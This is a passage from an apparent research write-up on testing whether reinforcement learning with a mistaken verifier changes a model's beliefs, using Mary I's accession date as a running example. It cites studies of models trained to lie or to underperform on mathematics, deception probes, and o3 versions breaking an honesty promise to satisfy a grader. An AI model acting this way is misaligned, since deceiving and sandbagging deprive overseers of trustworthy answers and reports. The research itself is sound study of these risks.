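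Cooney and colleagues built 13 models of their own. To verify the hidden beliefs, they discarded any reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks that used the belief indirectly, such as translating into French, where a speaker's gender can change the wording. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of new cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. Implanted beliefs can therefore carry over to new tasks, but how often they do varies, so the experimenters would have to measure it for every fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also warns against assuming that a model believes a fact because it trained on documents about it.

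### Classifying the replies

The experimenters would ask each question directly and also request short biographies or descriptions that normally include the fact.

| Outcome | Short question | Biography |
|---|---|---|
| True answer kept | "1553" | Gives 1553 |
| Switching | "1554" | Gives 1554 |
| Hedging | "The 1550s" or "1553, I think" | Gives a vague or doubtful date |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Says that it doesn't know the date |
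| Omission | Not possible | Doesn't mention the date |

Other false answers need their own category. A judge should sort the replies using the true answer, without being told which page the verifier used, and people should check a sample. The training verifier can't sort them because it would count 1554 as correct.

For biographies, the experimenters should choose facts that the untrained model includes perhaps half to 90% of the time. If it always includes a fact, the reward has no omissions to reinforce. The biographies should also be short, because one uncredited claim lowers a precision score by 0.2 if there are five claims but by only 0.05 if there are 20.

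### Testing whether the model kept the fact

To test what the model believes, experimenters can force an answer when the model abstains, or ask a direct question when it omits the fact from a biography. They should intervene as lightly as possible. Cooney and colleagues consider it reasonable to start the model's reply with "The answer is", but warn that adding part of the answer might change the belief being tested.

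If the model switches, the experimenters have to approach the fact from other directions:

- They could rephrase the question, ask it in another language, or reverse it by asking who became queen of England in 1553.
- They could set a task that depends on the date, such as calculating how many years passed between Mary's accession and the Spanish Armada of 1588. The answer is 35 if the model relies on 1553 and 34 if it relies on 1554. This should take place in a new conversation, so that the model can't work from its earlier answer.
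- They could fit a probe to the activations for unrelated true and false statements, then check whether it rates 1553 or 1554 as more likely to be true.

Before training, the model should pass all of these tests on every fact in the study. After training, researchers should compare each fact's results with those from the run where the fact had a supporting page, because reinforcement learning may weaken recall slightly even when every verdict is correct. None of the tests should be part of the reward.

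Probes are the hardest of these tests to interpret. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. They also trained stricter probes to detect any consistent difference between false statements and true ones, including implanted truths. These probes identified most implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of five about earlier events. Even a successful probe might detect something other than disbelief, such as the unusually frequent expressions of surprise in synthetic documents.

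In the study by Cooney and colleagues, three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median accuracies of 81–85% when a prompt told the model to lie. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to 50–65%, where 50% is chance. A judge that read the model's reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had verified the beliefs by looking for them in that same reasoning. This circularity is hard to avoid, because confirming a hidden belief requires a method that already detects it. If a probe fails to find 1553 in a model that answers 1554, the probe may be at fault, so the failure is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten 1553.

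### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely meaning | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is common only when the page supports the rival | The reward for the rival causes the switch | The page may also support other answers close to the rival |
| Abstention rises equally with all three faulty pages | The model finds "I don't know" before it finds the rival | The model may be abstaining more on everything |
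| True answers survive silent pages only under a contradiction-only reward | Credit for unverifiable claims protects true ones | The credit may protect false answers just as well |
| The model abstains but is right when forced to answer | It withholds the fact | It may recall the date but no longer use it elsewhere |
| The model switches, but other tasks still rely on the true date | It has learned a reply to one question | It may store both dates, or longer training might spread the change |
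| The model switches, and other tasks follow the rival | Its belief has changed | It may be giving whatever it expects a grader to accept |
| Implanted facts give way more often than facts from pretraining | Implanted beliefs are shallower | The model may have recalled them less reliably from the start |
| The four pages lead to the same replies | Mistaken verdicts have little effect | The rival may never have come up, or the drift penalty may be too strong |

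Some of these alternatives can be tested with records from the same runs. A general shift toward "I don't know" would show up as abstention on facts with supporting pages, and the training logs could be used to count how often each rival came up. To test whether credit for unverifiable claims also protects falsehoods, the experimenters could add silent pages for questions that the model usually gets wrong. They would then know exactly what fraction of the credited claims are true, which was not known in the Binary RAR experiments.

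Testing whether the model is following a grader takes more work. Højmark and colleagues found that a model's tendency to follow a grader can grow during reinforcement learning. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from before any safety training, on a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described a grader rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents that described one rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

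The same method could test a model that has switched to 1554. One copy would train on documents saying that graders accept whatever a web page states, and another on documents saying that graders accept only what historians have established. Neither set would mention Mary I. If the second copy went back to 1553 while the first kept answering 1554, the model would still have the true date and be choosing its answer to suit the grader. If both kept answering 1554, the result would fit either a changed belief or a habit of giving that date in a model that has no concept of a grader. Such a habit is plausible for the small models in most of these experiments.
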